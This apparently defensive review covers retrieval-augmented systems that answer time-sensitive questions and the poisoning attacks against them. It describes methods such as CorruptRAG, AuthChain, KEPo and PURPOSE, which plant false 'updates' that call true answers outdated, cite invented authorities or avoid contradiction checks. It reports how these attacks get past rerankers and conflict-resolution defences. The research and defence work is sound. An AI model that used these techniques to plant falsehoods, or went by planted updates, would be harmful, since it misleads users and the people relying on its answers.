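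Legal questions often concern the past, because a court may have to apply the rules in force when something happened. Someone who asks how US judges in 2010 treated an agency's reading of a law needs the *Chevron* doctrine, even though the Supreme Court has since overruled it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, warns that a system can favour recent material both when it retrieves passages and when its model reasons about them. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) found in its tests that ordinary retrieval substantially improved answers about the present but worsened answers about the past.

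Even without a recency bonus, the wording of a question can skew results toward one period. In *HistoRAG* (2026), a study of retrieval for historians, queries in the vocabulary of the 1970s drew 72% of their passages from that decade and none from the 1950s. Searching each period separately restored the balance. Separate searches suit a question about how a debate developed, but they would be wasteful for a question about who is chief executive today.

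### Sorting questions by the time they ask about

A system can avoid some of these errors by classifying the question before ranking passages. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026) uses a small classifier, called a router, to label each question as current, historical or timeless. For a current question, the system keeps the passages that best match the question's wording and puts the latest first. For a historical question, it looks for passages about the named subject within a window around the relevant date.

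The width of the window depends on how precise the question is about time. It starts at about four months on either side of an exact date, one year on either side of a bare year, and five years on either side of a decade. If no passage falls inside, the window widens up to a limit. A passage that says "from 2015 to 2021" counts as an exact match for 2019, even though it never mentions that year.

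The comparison included a system that ranked by similarity, one whose scores decayed with each year of distance from the date asked about, and one that kept passages within two years of that date:

| Test | Similarity only | Yearly decay | Two-year window | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 questions from templates | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 193 questions about six subjects | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
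| 500 questions on Wikipedia articles | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The top two rows give the share of exactly correct answers. The bottom row gives the share of questions for which the chosen sentence matched the right answer. Gradual decay barely helped. A firm window helped a lot on the template questions, where every passage had an accurate date, but only a little on the Wikipedia articles. More than a fifth of the Wikipedia passages were dated either 1970, as a placeholder, or the subject's year of birth, so a date filter could discard the paragraph that contained the answer.

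The router's lead over the two-year window is statistically significant only for the 193 questions, and the adaptive window doesn't explain it. When Agarwal and colleagues used a fixed two-year window in their system, its scores on the two template-based tests stayed the same. Removing the filter that keeps only passages about the named subject lowered the score on the 193 questions from 0.76 to 0.70. Letting the router skip retrieval for some questions added no correct answers. All the systems copied their answers from the text, so the results are weak evidence of how a language model would use the same passages.

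Routing also introduces errors. An early trained router was fully right on only 12 of 36 trick questions, such as timeless ones that mention a year. A later version treated "In 2022, who held the position of CEO of Twitter / X?" as a question about the present, which would make the system search for the current chief executive. After more training, the router was right on 29 of the 36 and matched the hand-written rules on all 770 test questions, but it didn't beat them. *Re3* (Cao, Cheng and Ouyang, 2025) avoids fixed classes by training a component to balance relevance and recency separately for each query.

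Many questions involve more than one date. *A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents ChronoQA, a set of 5,176 questions written from Chinese news published between 2019 and 2024. About half ask about a fixed time. Others compare events or use expressions such as "at the beginning of this year", so each question has a reference date. The time is implicit in 3,176 questions, and 1,915 need more than one document.

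One ChronoQA question asks how the Nasdaq share index performed on the opening day of a youth forum. The system has to find the date of the forum before it can search for the index. A date filter doesn't help with that, and across the whole set it lowered recall, the share of the needed passages that the system found among its top five:

| Method | All questions | Questions that need several documents |
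|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Date filter | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Splitting the question into parts | 0.62 | 0.45 |

*TEMPO* (2026), another set of retrieval questions, has nine classes of question, including comparisons between periods and the causes of events. A router with three labels can't represent such questions, so an operator should first split them into simpler questions and route each one.

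### Temporal graphs

Another approach is to extract dated facts from the documents in advance. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a link labelled "chief executive" from Smith to company X. An ordinary graph doesn't record dates, so after Jones replaces Smith, it may contain the same link for both.

*RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (Han, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) adds a date to every link in a graph and keeps links with different dates side by side. A second graph arranges the dates into days, months, quarters and years, with a summary of events for each. A language model works out which periods a question concerns. The system then finds the links most similar to the question, gives a score of zero to any outside those periods, and uses the rest to choose passages from the original documents. For broad questions about trends, it also draws on the summaries.

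They tested the system on transcripts of 480 quarterly earnings calls held by 24 companies between 2020 and 2024. A typical question asks in which quarter a company's revenue grew fastest. On questions about 2020 to 2023, 60% of the answer content was correct and 21% was wrong, compared with 39% and 29% for plain retrieval. In the remaining cases the system declined to answer. Three graph systems without this treatment of time got only about 41% right, which suggests that the dates matter more than the graph. The same model got 90% right when it was given the correct passages directly, so retrieval still accounts for most of the errors.

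The results held up when the collection grew. After Han and colleagues added the transcripts from 2024, the share of correct content fell by about one point on the old questions and was 62% on new ones. The update took 3.6 million tokens of language-model processing, compared with 37.8 million for GraphRAG, an earlier system that rewrites all its summaries. Even so, the model had to process roughly ten times the length of each transcript to add it, while plain retrieval can add documents without a language model.

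Quarterly results suit this design because each figure belongs to a stated period. But a link that records Smith as chief executive in March 2021 doesn't show when Smith left, so to answer a question about the current chief executive, the system still has to determine whether the latest link applies.

Yadav settles that question with a rule. The software stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "service", "port" and "8000". If a later statement gives a different value for the same subject and relation, the software marks the old fact as ended and stops retrieving it. Yadav, who develops the software commercially, tested the rule on four sets of 20 to 30 changes, all written from templates. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases with plain retrieval and in 0% to 3% with the rule. Yadav acknowledges that extracting such facts from ordinary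 prose is harder.

Because the rule always accepts the latest statement, a single false update about company X would remove Smith from every later search for current information.

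## Who can insert documents, and how few they need

A false update can remove Smith from company X's records only if somebody gets it into a source that the system reads. In some systems only a few hundred employees could do that, and in others anyone with a forum account could. An operator can work out who could do it by writing a threat model, which lists who might attack the system, what they know about it and what they can change.

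### Writing a threat model

The operator first lists the sources and, for each one, everyone who can add or edit text, even indirectly. A company's corpus may be closed to the public, but if the software copies incoming emails, support tickets or supplier catalogues into it, customers and suppliers can add text too.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, distinguish an attacker who knows nothing about its components from one who has a copy of its reranker, which is realistic because many rerankers are public. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, also consider what the attacker knows about the defences. When they tested their own filter on one set of questions, 3% of attacks succeeded if the attacker was unaware of the filter, compared with 32% if the attacker knew that such a filter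 existed and reworded the planted text. A slower extra check reduced the 32% to 15%. An operator who relies on a published defence should plan for attackers who know about it.

The last entry is how many passages each person can place. Researchers usually count documents when they study poisoning, but a 3,000-word file splits into 30 passages of 100 words, so a supplier limited to one file could still fill a list of five results. Limiting how many results can come from one document prevents this.

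The answers differ widely between common settings:

| Setting | Who can add or change text | What an outsider can learn | What limits the number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed company corpus | Staff, suppliers, and anyone whose messages the system copies | Little about the contents, but the models may be public | Access rights and upload limits |
| Editable reference site | Almost anyone | Every page and its history of edits | Other editors, if they notice |
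| Open web search | Anyone with a website or a forum account | Which pages appear for a given search | Search rankings and forum moderators |

Editors of a reference site may undo a false edit quickly, but the operator's crawler can copy the page before they do. If the crawler visits once a week at a random time, the chance that it copies an edit lasting one hour is 1 in 168. If it does, the system will keep that text until the next visit. An attacker who can predict the visit is much more likely to succeed, so the crawler shouldn't follow a fixed timetable. Some falsehoods last far longer. Zhang and colleagues cite the "Zhemao hoaxes", hundreds of invented articles about Russian history that a single editor wrote for Chinese Wikipedia. They were discovered in 2022, after more than a decade.

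### The two conditions

Since the retriever must return a poisoned document and its claim must then prevail with the model, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(prevails | retrieved)

If the retriever returns a poisoned document for 60% of relevant questions and the model repeats its claim in half of those cases, the attack succeeds on 30% of the questions. Halving either rate halves the attack's success rate, so a defence can target either retrieval or how the model uses the document.

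The two conditions call for different kinds of text. A retriever ranks text higher when it resembles the question, but the model must also be able to get a clear and credible answer from it. Text that repeats the question's words may rank highly but read oddly, and a component that checks the text more closely can detect that.

Many tests measure only the second factor because they give the false passage directly to the model. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test in which the marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company beside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, was the only one that consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company existed. The second factor can vary greatly between models, so success rates measured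 on older or smaller models may be too high for the best current ones.

### From five passages to one

PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted passages per question. Bin Munir and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026 with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 100 questions from each of three public question sets. It succeeded on 67% of the questions from Natural Questions (Google searches), 64% of those from MS MARCO (Bing searches) and 87% of those from HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one article). The retriever returned 50 passages for each question, so the attack succeeded at these rates even though the planted passages were at most a tenth of the evidence.

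These systems had no reranker. Yang and colleagues added one that chose the best five of 100 candidates, and tested it on 500 questions from each set with Llama 3 8B as the answering model. They had trained the reranker on ordinary documents only, without any examples of attacks. Before scoring, their software also added the question to every candidate, which removed the advantage of planted passages that already repeated it. On Natural Questions, with five planted passages per question, the attack success rates were:

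| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 73% | 35% |
| CorruptRAG, which calls the true answer outdated | 86% | 3% |
| Instructions to the model (prompt injection) | 67% | 2% |
| New attack, attacker knows nothing about the components | 92% | 63% |
| New attack, attacker has the reranker | 82% | 72% |

A reranker therefore takes few resources and helps block older attacks, but Yang and colleagues overcame much of this defense by writing passages that read like a good reference article. The stronger version of their attack also changed about 1% of the characters in a passage to raise its rank.

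Keeping the reranker secret gives limited protection. On MS MARCO, the version of the attack that used no inside knowledge succeeded on 41% of questions, compared with 53% for the informed version. On HotpotQA, both succeeded on 73%. An attacker can also tune text to a public reranker and use it against a different one. This succeeded on 51% of MS MARCO questions, compared with 58% when the text was tuned to the right reranker.

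With a single planted passage per question, the informed version still succeeded on 59% of Natural Questions and 32% of MS MARCO. These rates are high for one passage, but even without an attack, the system answered only 37% of Natural Questions correctly with the reranker and 33% without it.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports still higher success rates with one planted document per question, which presents the false answer as a recent change. Across four models with four to eight billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO. But the main tests indexed only 115 to 9,139 genuine passages, depending on the dataset, all belonging to the 100 chosen questions. The planted document competed with few others, so these figures are better evidence that models accept such a document's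 answer than that a retriever would find it in a full corpus.

### Why a large corpus gives little protection

The full Natural Questions corpus has 2,681,468 documents, so five planted passages make up about two in every million. They can still be retrieved because most of the genuine documents never compete with them for a place in the results.

A planted passage's rank is one more than the number of genuine passages that score higher for the same question. If company X adds a million canteen menus and invoices to its corpus, none of them will outscore the planted passage on a question about the chief executive, so its rank won't change. If the system retrieves five passages and five planted ones outrank everything else, all the evidence the model reads is planted.

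Other passages on the same question offer some protection. Suppose nine genuine passages name the chief executive and the system retrieves five. A planted passage has to outscore at least five of the nine to be retrieved. If only three genuine passages deal with the question, any planted passage that is closer to the subject than the rest of the corpus will be retrieved, since at most three can rank above it. An operator can therefore estimate exposure by counting the trustworthy passages that answer each important question, while the total size of the corpus is almost useless for this estimate.

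Subjects that nobody has written about are the easiest targets. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly did not appear in answers.

### Agents that search the web

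A deep-research agent runs many searches for each question, but Zhang and colleagues found in a May 2026 study that these searches often lead back to the same few pages. Anyone can edit some of those pages, so a planted text may not get lost among other sources.

Researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from platforms for user-generated content, mostly Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. One YouTube video turned up for all 11 questions in a set comparing products.

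To simulate an attack without touching the real web, their software intercepted the search results. Whenever a search returned the chosen page, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product, service or place to the short extract shown with the result. If no search returned the page, nothing changed. With one altered page per topic, the results were:

| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invented item, if the page was returned | Report named it, all runs |
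|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The study's headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column, which excludes runs where the attack failed at the first condition. Altering three pages per topic raised the overall rates to 41%, 46% and 33%.

Planted text also worked when it was a small part of a longer source. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end, and the added text made up at most 4% of everything retrieved. When a search returned an altered thread, the report named the invented item in 30% to 53% of cases. The results also depended heavily on the subject. With one altered page, STORM named a fictitious roadside-assistance service every time it received the planted text, but never an invented cryptocurrency.

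After an early version of the study became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements said people were already trying to plant such text, and they changed how they moderate. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. The planted text reached Co-STORM in 99 cases, and 46 reports (10% of the total) named a compound that doesn't exist.

The simulation couldn't show how long moderators would have left the text in place or whether Google would have indexed it. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack any commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing falsehoods on the real web, so they could only compare the sources those agents cite. User-generated pages made up 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI Deep Research. The real exposure may be higher, because a page can influence a report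 without being cited. Still, the difference suggests that developers can greatly reduce an agent's reliance on user-generated pages.

The simplest way to keep out documents planted on user-editable platforms is to block those platforms. When Zhang and colleagues removed eight large ones from Co-STORM's results, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automatic quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score is not very sensitive to where information comes from. Blocking also discards the first-hand experience that makes forums useful, and it misses smaller sites that anyone can edit. A more selective approach is to measure which editable pages one's own system retrieves across many questions and review those first.

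### Evidence from deployed systems

AI search tools often cite unreliable pages, but a bad citation doesn't prove an attack. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The writer wasn't trying to mislead a search tool. To prove manipulation, an investigator has to show that somebody planted the text to mislead and that the system's answer relied on it.

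Tests in which the investigators plant the text themselves meet both requirements. The invented concept that four tools cited is one example. In another, which Luo (2025) presented at the USENIX Security conference, online documentation for a fake digital-currency platform misled AI search tools. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, by the marketing company Ahrefs, describes a test in which Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on a planted article over a brand's official FAQ. They repeated the article's false account of who had founded the brand and where it was based. AI tools could give the wrong name for company X's chief executive in the same way, even if the company's own website has the right one. These tests prove that manipulation can work, but they don't show how often criminals attempt it.

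The fake support contacts reported in September 2026 come closer to that. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes how the security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz found groups that post false customer-service numbers on social media and on government and university websites. A customer who asks ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overviews how to cancel a flight may receive one of these numbers and reach a call centre that charges far more than the official rate. The researchers' software detected active campaigns against 374 brands, including airlines, travel platforms and banks. This is strong evidence of deliberate planting, but the figure counts targeted brands, not wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often the campaigns succeed.

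Google and OpenAI didn't treat the findings as a security flaw. According to Globes, Google classified the report as "out of scope" for its reward programme, and OpenAI closed it as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. A single failed attempt to reproduce a wrong answer is weak evidence that the problem is gone. If an attack succeeds on 30% of runs, one repetition misses it 70% of the time, and five independent repetitions all miss it about 17%.

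One test measured a rate for shopping questions, although it covers a broader problem. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, summarises the test, which the company Podqi ran and The Verge reported in November 2026. Podqi asked about 151 or so brands, including which websites sell them and whether they ship abroad. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These sites impersonated real shops, used the names of closed ones or sold imitations. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% included it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper against it.

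Podqi's percentages measure poor source choice. The owner of a fake shop wants to deceive customers and may never have thought about chatbots, and an ordinary search engine might list the same site. Android Authority reports a similar case in which copies of the closed British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's website appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Researchers suspected poisoning but hadn't shown it. The harm to the shopper is the same whether or not anyone meant to manipulate the chatbot, but the remedy may differ. Checking who owns a site would exclude many fake shops, but it wouldn't catch a false phone number on a genuine university website. Smaller brands fared worst in Podqi's test, perhaps because fewer genuine pages compete with the fake ones.

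Chatbots did better on foreign propaganda. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots and search engines questions based on falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Because governments had spread these claims on purpose, the test measures resistance to real disinformation, though not to text written for one particular question. Journalists have probably already examined many of the claims, which would give chatbots genuine passages that contradict them.

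## Why false updates are hard to reject

Chatbots can debunk a well-known propaganda claim partly because journalists have already examined it. If an attacker has just invented an event, no such reporting exists, and the model's ignorance of the event doesn't prove that it never happened. *Memory vs. Context?* uses an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model trained before that final still remembers Argentina as the champion, and it should accept a passage that names the new one.

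A retrieval system therefore needs some preference for new information. This preference works well when the people who write dates and announcements have no reason to lie. But an attacker who knows about it can fake the signs the system uses to identify new information.

### What a date alone can do

The simplest sign is a publication date. A recency formula ranks newer documents higher by design, and language models used as rerankers seem to do the same without being instructed to. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 129 search queries. For each query, a keyword search supplied 100 passages, and the model sorted them by relevance. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of every passage and had the model sort them again. The passage at rank 100 was dated January 1, 2025, and each passage above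 it was dated one year earlier, back to 1926 for the top passage.

The dates raised the average publication year of the top ten by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and query set. Neighbouring passages were a year apart, so a rise of 4.8 years means the new top ten came from about five ranks lower on average. One passage moved 95 places.

In a second experiment, four of the models chose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. The table gives the results of both experiments on the same set of queries:

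| Model | Rise in the top ten's average year | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.8 | 9% |

These figures probably overstate the bias. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them would make the group newer, and adding any text to two equally good passages might reverse a close choice between them. Fang and colleagues don't report a control in which every passage has the same date. Still, random shuffling could have made the passages ranked 11 to 20 older or newer, and they became newer for every model. All seven models came out in 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

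### Calling the true answer outdated

A recent date may lift a false passage above the genuine ones, but it doesn't explain why they disagree with it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added that explanation in an attack called CorruptRAG, which plants a single passage presenting the true answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest. In a system that retrieved five passages per question, the attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across four GPT models and three question sets. A single PoisonedRAG passage, which asserts the false answer without discrediting the true one, succeeded on 48% to 83%.

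Adding more correct passages reduced CorruptRAG's success rate much less than PoisonedRAG's. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's rate fell from 69% to 14%, while the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. After a real change, one would expect many older sources to give the old answer, so a passage that calls them outdated already explains why they disagree with it. This is the same problem as with the nine passages that name Smith.

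Zhang and colleagues also used a language model as a detector. It caught 95% of prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG passages. In the CorruptRAG test, it wrongly flagged 20% of genuine passages, so it was twice as likely to remove a genuine passage as a poisoned one.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared CorruptRAG with an ordinary contradiction, using GPT-5-mini and 921 questions. The rates below cover questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted passage:

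| System | Ordinary contradiction | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 49% | 82% |
| Agent that can search again | 15% | 44% |

Most of the difference probably comes from calling the other sources outdated, although the CorruptRAG passages also repeated the question, which may have helped.

Attackers can also make a false update more persuasive by attributing it to an authority. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that uses a single document covering every part of the question, with a recent date and a suitable institution's supposed endorsement. Its average success rate across six models was 78% on Natural Questions, 82% on MS MARCO and 87% on HotpotQA. A separate experiment measured the effect of the date and endorsement on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. When three quarters of the documents were correct, false documents misled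 GPT-4o on 2.5% of the questions without these additions and 46% with them.

A false update can cite an institution that never endorsed it, because the institution's name is only text in the passage. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products, each labelled with an invented source. Most of the models favoured claims attributed to government agencies and newspapers over those attributed to private individuals and social media accounts. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference. An attacker can write the source label and, with enough access, also repeat the claim.

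ToxicRAG, the attack by Lu and colleagues, combines a story about how a fact has changed with several supposed authorities. It beat the strongest earlier attack in their tests by 0 to 11 percentage points, so the more elaborate story added only a little.

### False histories in a knowledge graph

Systems that turn documents into a graph of linked facts are harder to poison with a bare assertion. The false claim has few links to genuine facts, so the system rarely retrieves it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, get around this by starting from the true fact and adding a dated series of invented events that ends in the false answer. The software then links the falsehood to genuine entries. Averaged over three question sets, the success rates included:

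| System | CorruptRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, searching individual facts | 54% | 72% |
| GraphRAG, searching topic summaries | 19% | 32% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 52% | 62% |
| Plain retrieval | 80% | 80% |

KEPo's invented history helped the attack only against systems that had a graph to link it to. Three defenses each lowered KEPo's success against GraphRAG by less than one point: rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in the text, and scanning for suspicious phrases.

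Chen and colleagues didn't test a temporal graph like the one built from earnings calls. Such a graph might be more vulnerable to false updates because it is designed to treat the latest event in a dated series as current.

### An event that contradicts nothing

The CorruptRAG and AuthChain attacks contradict the model's memory, so a system that looks for contradictions can often catch them. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AstuteRAG, which compares the passages with the model's own memory, on newer models and found that it held AuthChain's success rate to between 4% and 28%. The paper then presents an attack designed to avoid the contradiction.

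PURPOSE, published in August 2026, starts from facts that a language model has probably learned and adds an invented event that could have followed them. Suppose the model has learned that Smith became chief executive of company X in 2019. A passage claiming that Jones has held the job since 2018 contradicts this, but a passage reporting that Smith resigned last week and that the board appointed Jones changes the answer to who runs the company without contradicting it.

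If F stands for the known facts and e for the invented event, the attack has to meet three conditions:

- F and e are consistent with each other.
- F and e together imply the attacker's answer.
- e on its own rules out the old answer.

A genuine report of Smith's resignation meets the same conditions, except that it gives the new, correct answer instead of the attacker's. Checking for contradictions therefore can't distinguish the genuine report from the false one.

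Wang and colleagues tested the attack on AstuteRAG and two other methods for resolving conflicts, FaithfulRAG and MADAM-RAG. FaithfulRAG checks the passages against facts that the model states beforehand. In MADAM-RAG, several copies of the model each read one passage and then debate the answer. They tested each method with five models and three sets of 100 questions, for 45 settings in total. They planted one document per question, and the system retrieved five passages.

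PURPOSE had a higher success rate than PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and a third attack, PARADOX, in 35 of the 45 settings. It averaged 38% against AstuteRAG, 79% against FaithfulRAG and 33% against MADAM-RAG, which was 6 to 15 points above the best of the other three. These rates count answers that treat the true and false claims as equally plausible. On Natural Questions they were:

| Model | Plain retrieval | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
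|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82% | 61% | 80% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 71% | 81% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 32% | 78% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 60% | 19% | 79% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 11% | 76% | 21% |

FaithfulRAG gave almost no protection, and for three of the five models the attack succeeded more often against it than against plain retrieval. The attack succeeded less often against MADAM-RAG, but the lower rates overstate its protection because it often failed to answer at all. With GPT-5.2, it answered only 36% of the questions correctly even without an attack.

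One question was which player had won the most MVP (Most Valuable Player) awards in the NBA, the US basketball league. The correct answer is Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six. The planted document contained a false report that a 2024 revision of the league's records had transferred one of his awards to Michael Jordan. With AstuteRAG, the model gave Abdul-Jabbar's six awards from memory with high confidence, but answered "Jordan" after reading the document. FaithfulRAG's check found no conflict, because a later correction is compatible with the earlier totals. MADAM-RAG rejected the revision as unsupported in the first round but finally accepted both answers, because one copy of the model kept producing arguments for Jordan.

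The count of 35 excludes CorruptRAG, which Wang and colleagues reproduced separately with four of the models. PURPOSE was stronger overall than CorruptRAG against the three methods for resolving conflicts, but not in every setting. With plain retrieval and GPT-5.2, for example, CorruptRAG succeeded on 91% of Natural Questions.

### Does GPT-5.2 resist falsehoods or change?

GPT-5.2 with AstuteRAG is the clearest exception to the PURPOSE attack's success. On Natural Questions, it gave only the false answer in 9% of cases and presented both the correct and false answers as plausible in another 2%. The attack reduced its accuracy from 89% to 84%. But its resistance varied with the attack and the questions. CorruptRAG succeeded against the same combination on 18% of questions from Natural Questions and 49% from HotpotQA.

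The rate may be low because GPT-5.2 is good at recognising invented events, or because it relies on what it learned in training whenever a passage reports a change that it didn't learn about. Wang and colleagues tested no genuine updates, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Natural Questions is also poorly suited to the comparison, since it dates from 2019 and they classified only 18 of the 100 questions from it as being about facts that change over time.

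Trusting memory in this way would cause errors on facts that changed after training. The retriever returned PURPOSE's document for 83 of the 100 questions, and GPT-5.2 accepted the document's claim, at least in part, in about 13% of those cases. If the model treated genuine updates the same way, it would reject about 87% of them. The actual figure could be much lower, but measuring it would require a test with genuine updates from after the training cutoff.

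A model's memory isn't fully reliable even for changes before its training cutoff. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on 8,746 records of who held various positions. When a model could produce the newer holder's name, it still gave the older one by default 4% to 10% of the time. *Memory vs. Context?* found that rewording a question or adding unrelated prose can substantially change how much a model relies on its memory rather than on retrieved text.

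### The limit on reading text alone

With Smith and Jones, the attacker could write the company's announcement word for word. Real attackers may make mistakes, which a more general version of the argument about the two error rates allows for.

Let G(t) be the probability that a genuine update has the text t, and F(t) the probability that a false one does. A rule that sees only the text accepts t with some probability A(t), which is the same whoever wrote it. Adding up over all possible texts gives

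missed changes + accepted inventions = 1 − Σ A(t) × (G(t) − F(t))

The sum is smallest when the rule accepts every text that is more common among genuine updates than among false ones and rejects the rest. If attackers copy genuine updates perfectly, G and F are equal, and the sum is 1 for any rule.

Suppose 30% of false updates contain a mistake that never occurs in genuine ones, and the other 70% read exactly like genuine updates. A detector that rejects every update with such a mistake and accepts the rest keeps all genuine updates but also accepts 70% of the false ones. To halve that to 35%, it has to reject half of the updates without mistakes, including half of the genuine ones. A better model may find more of the mistakes, but once it has found them all, it can only reject more false updates by rejecting genuine ones too.

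The same reasoning shows why a sign of newness or authority loses its value once attackers copy it. Suppose 80% of genuine announcements name an official source and only 20% of false ones do. A named source then multiplies the odds that an announcement is genuine by four. If attackers learn this and always name a source, the factor falls to 0.8, so a named source is then slight evidence against the announcement.

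### Where forgeries go wrong

The published attacks differ somewhat from genuine updates. CorruptRAG and PURPOSE repeat or paraphrase the user's question so that the retriever will rank their text highly, which a company has little reason to do in a press release. This may be one reason the reranker tested by Yang and colleagues stopped nearly all CorruptRAG attacks. But the better-written passages that Yang and colleagues created themselves often got past it, so an attacker can correct this kind of mistake.

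Factual errors can be harder to keep out of a false update. The invented revision gave Jordan an award for 1977, the year he turned 14, but he didn't play in the NBA until 1984. A system that checked whether the revision was possible could have rejected it without an outside source, but FaithfulRAG compared the document with the players' award totals and didn't use Jordan's age.

A system can also check whether an answer could change at all. Wang and colleagues classified the answers to 43 of the 100 Natural Questions as fixed by definition or by the scope of the question. A system that identified these questions correctly could reject every reported update to their answers without rejecting a true one. The models seem to have made little use of this distinction. With plain retrieval, PURPOSE succeeded on 79% of the fixed questions, compared with 84% of those about changing facts. Another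 39 questions concerned settled facts that new evidence could revise, such as a historical record, so rejecting every update to them would sometimes be wrong.

These checks help little with the question about company X. Chief executives do resign, sometimes without warning, and nothing in the company's history rules out Jones's appointment. The attacker only has to report an ordinary event and leave out details that could be wrong. The system can still check such a claim, but it has to look for confirmation outside the passage.

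### Signals an attacker can't simply write

Some of the information available to a system comes from the passage's author, and some doesn't:

| Signal | Who or what determines it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date or institution named in the passage | The passage's author | An attacker can write anything |
| Number of passages that agree | Everyone who can publish them | One attacker may publish several |
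| Site that published the passage | The site's owner | Some sites let outsiders post |
| Time when the system first saw the passage | The operator's own records | A false update really is new |
| Model memory | Training data from before the cutoff | It can't confirm later changes |
| Whether the fact can change | The subject of the question | Many important facts can |

A retrieval system that records when it first found each page can detect one that claims to date from 2019 but appeared yesterday, but it can't use that record to tell a false announcement of a resignation from a genuine one, because both would be new.

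For company X, the publisher is the most useful of these signals. Anyone can copy the style of a company announcement, but posting one on the company's own leadership page requires access to its website. Outsiders can post on some trusted sites, as the false customer-service numbers found on university and government websites show, so the system also needs to know who can post on each part of a site. It has to identify the publisher from its own records of where it fetched the passage, since an attacker can write "published by company X" in the passage itself.

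## Recording where documents come from and when they apply

A system can look up who published a passage only if it stored that information when the document arrived. Few researchers have worked on this stage. Xu and colleagues classified 64 studies of attacks on RAG systems and 56 studies of defences by the stage at which the attack or defence first acts. In 42 of the attack studies, the attacker starts by getting text into the corpus. Only 4 of the defence studies act at this stage, and two of those trace a bad answer to its source afterwards instead of checking documents as they arrive.

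### Admitting a document

To check new documents, an operator needs a source register, which lists the sources the system may read and the subjects on which each has authority. For an assistant that company X runs for its customers, it might begin like this:

| Source | Authority on | How the system verifies it | Who approves changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership page | Who holds each post | Web address | Software, with spot checks |
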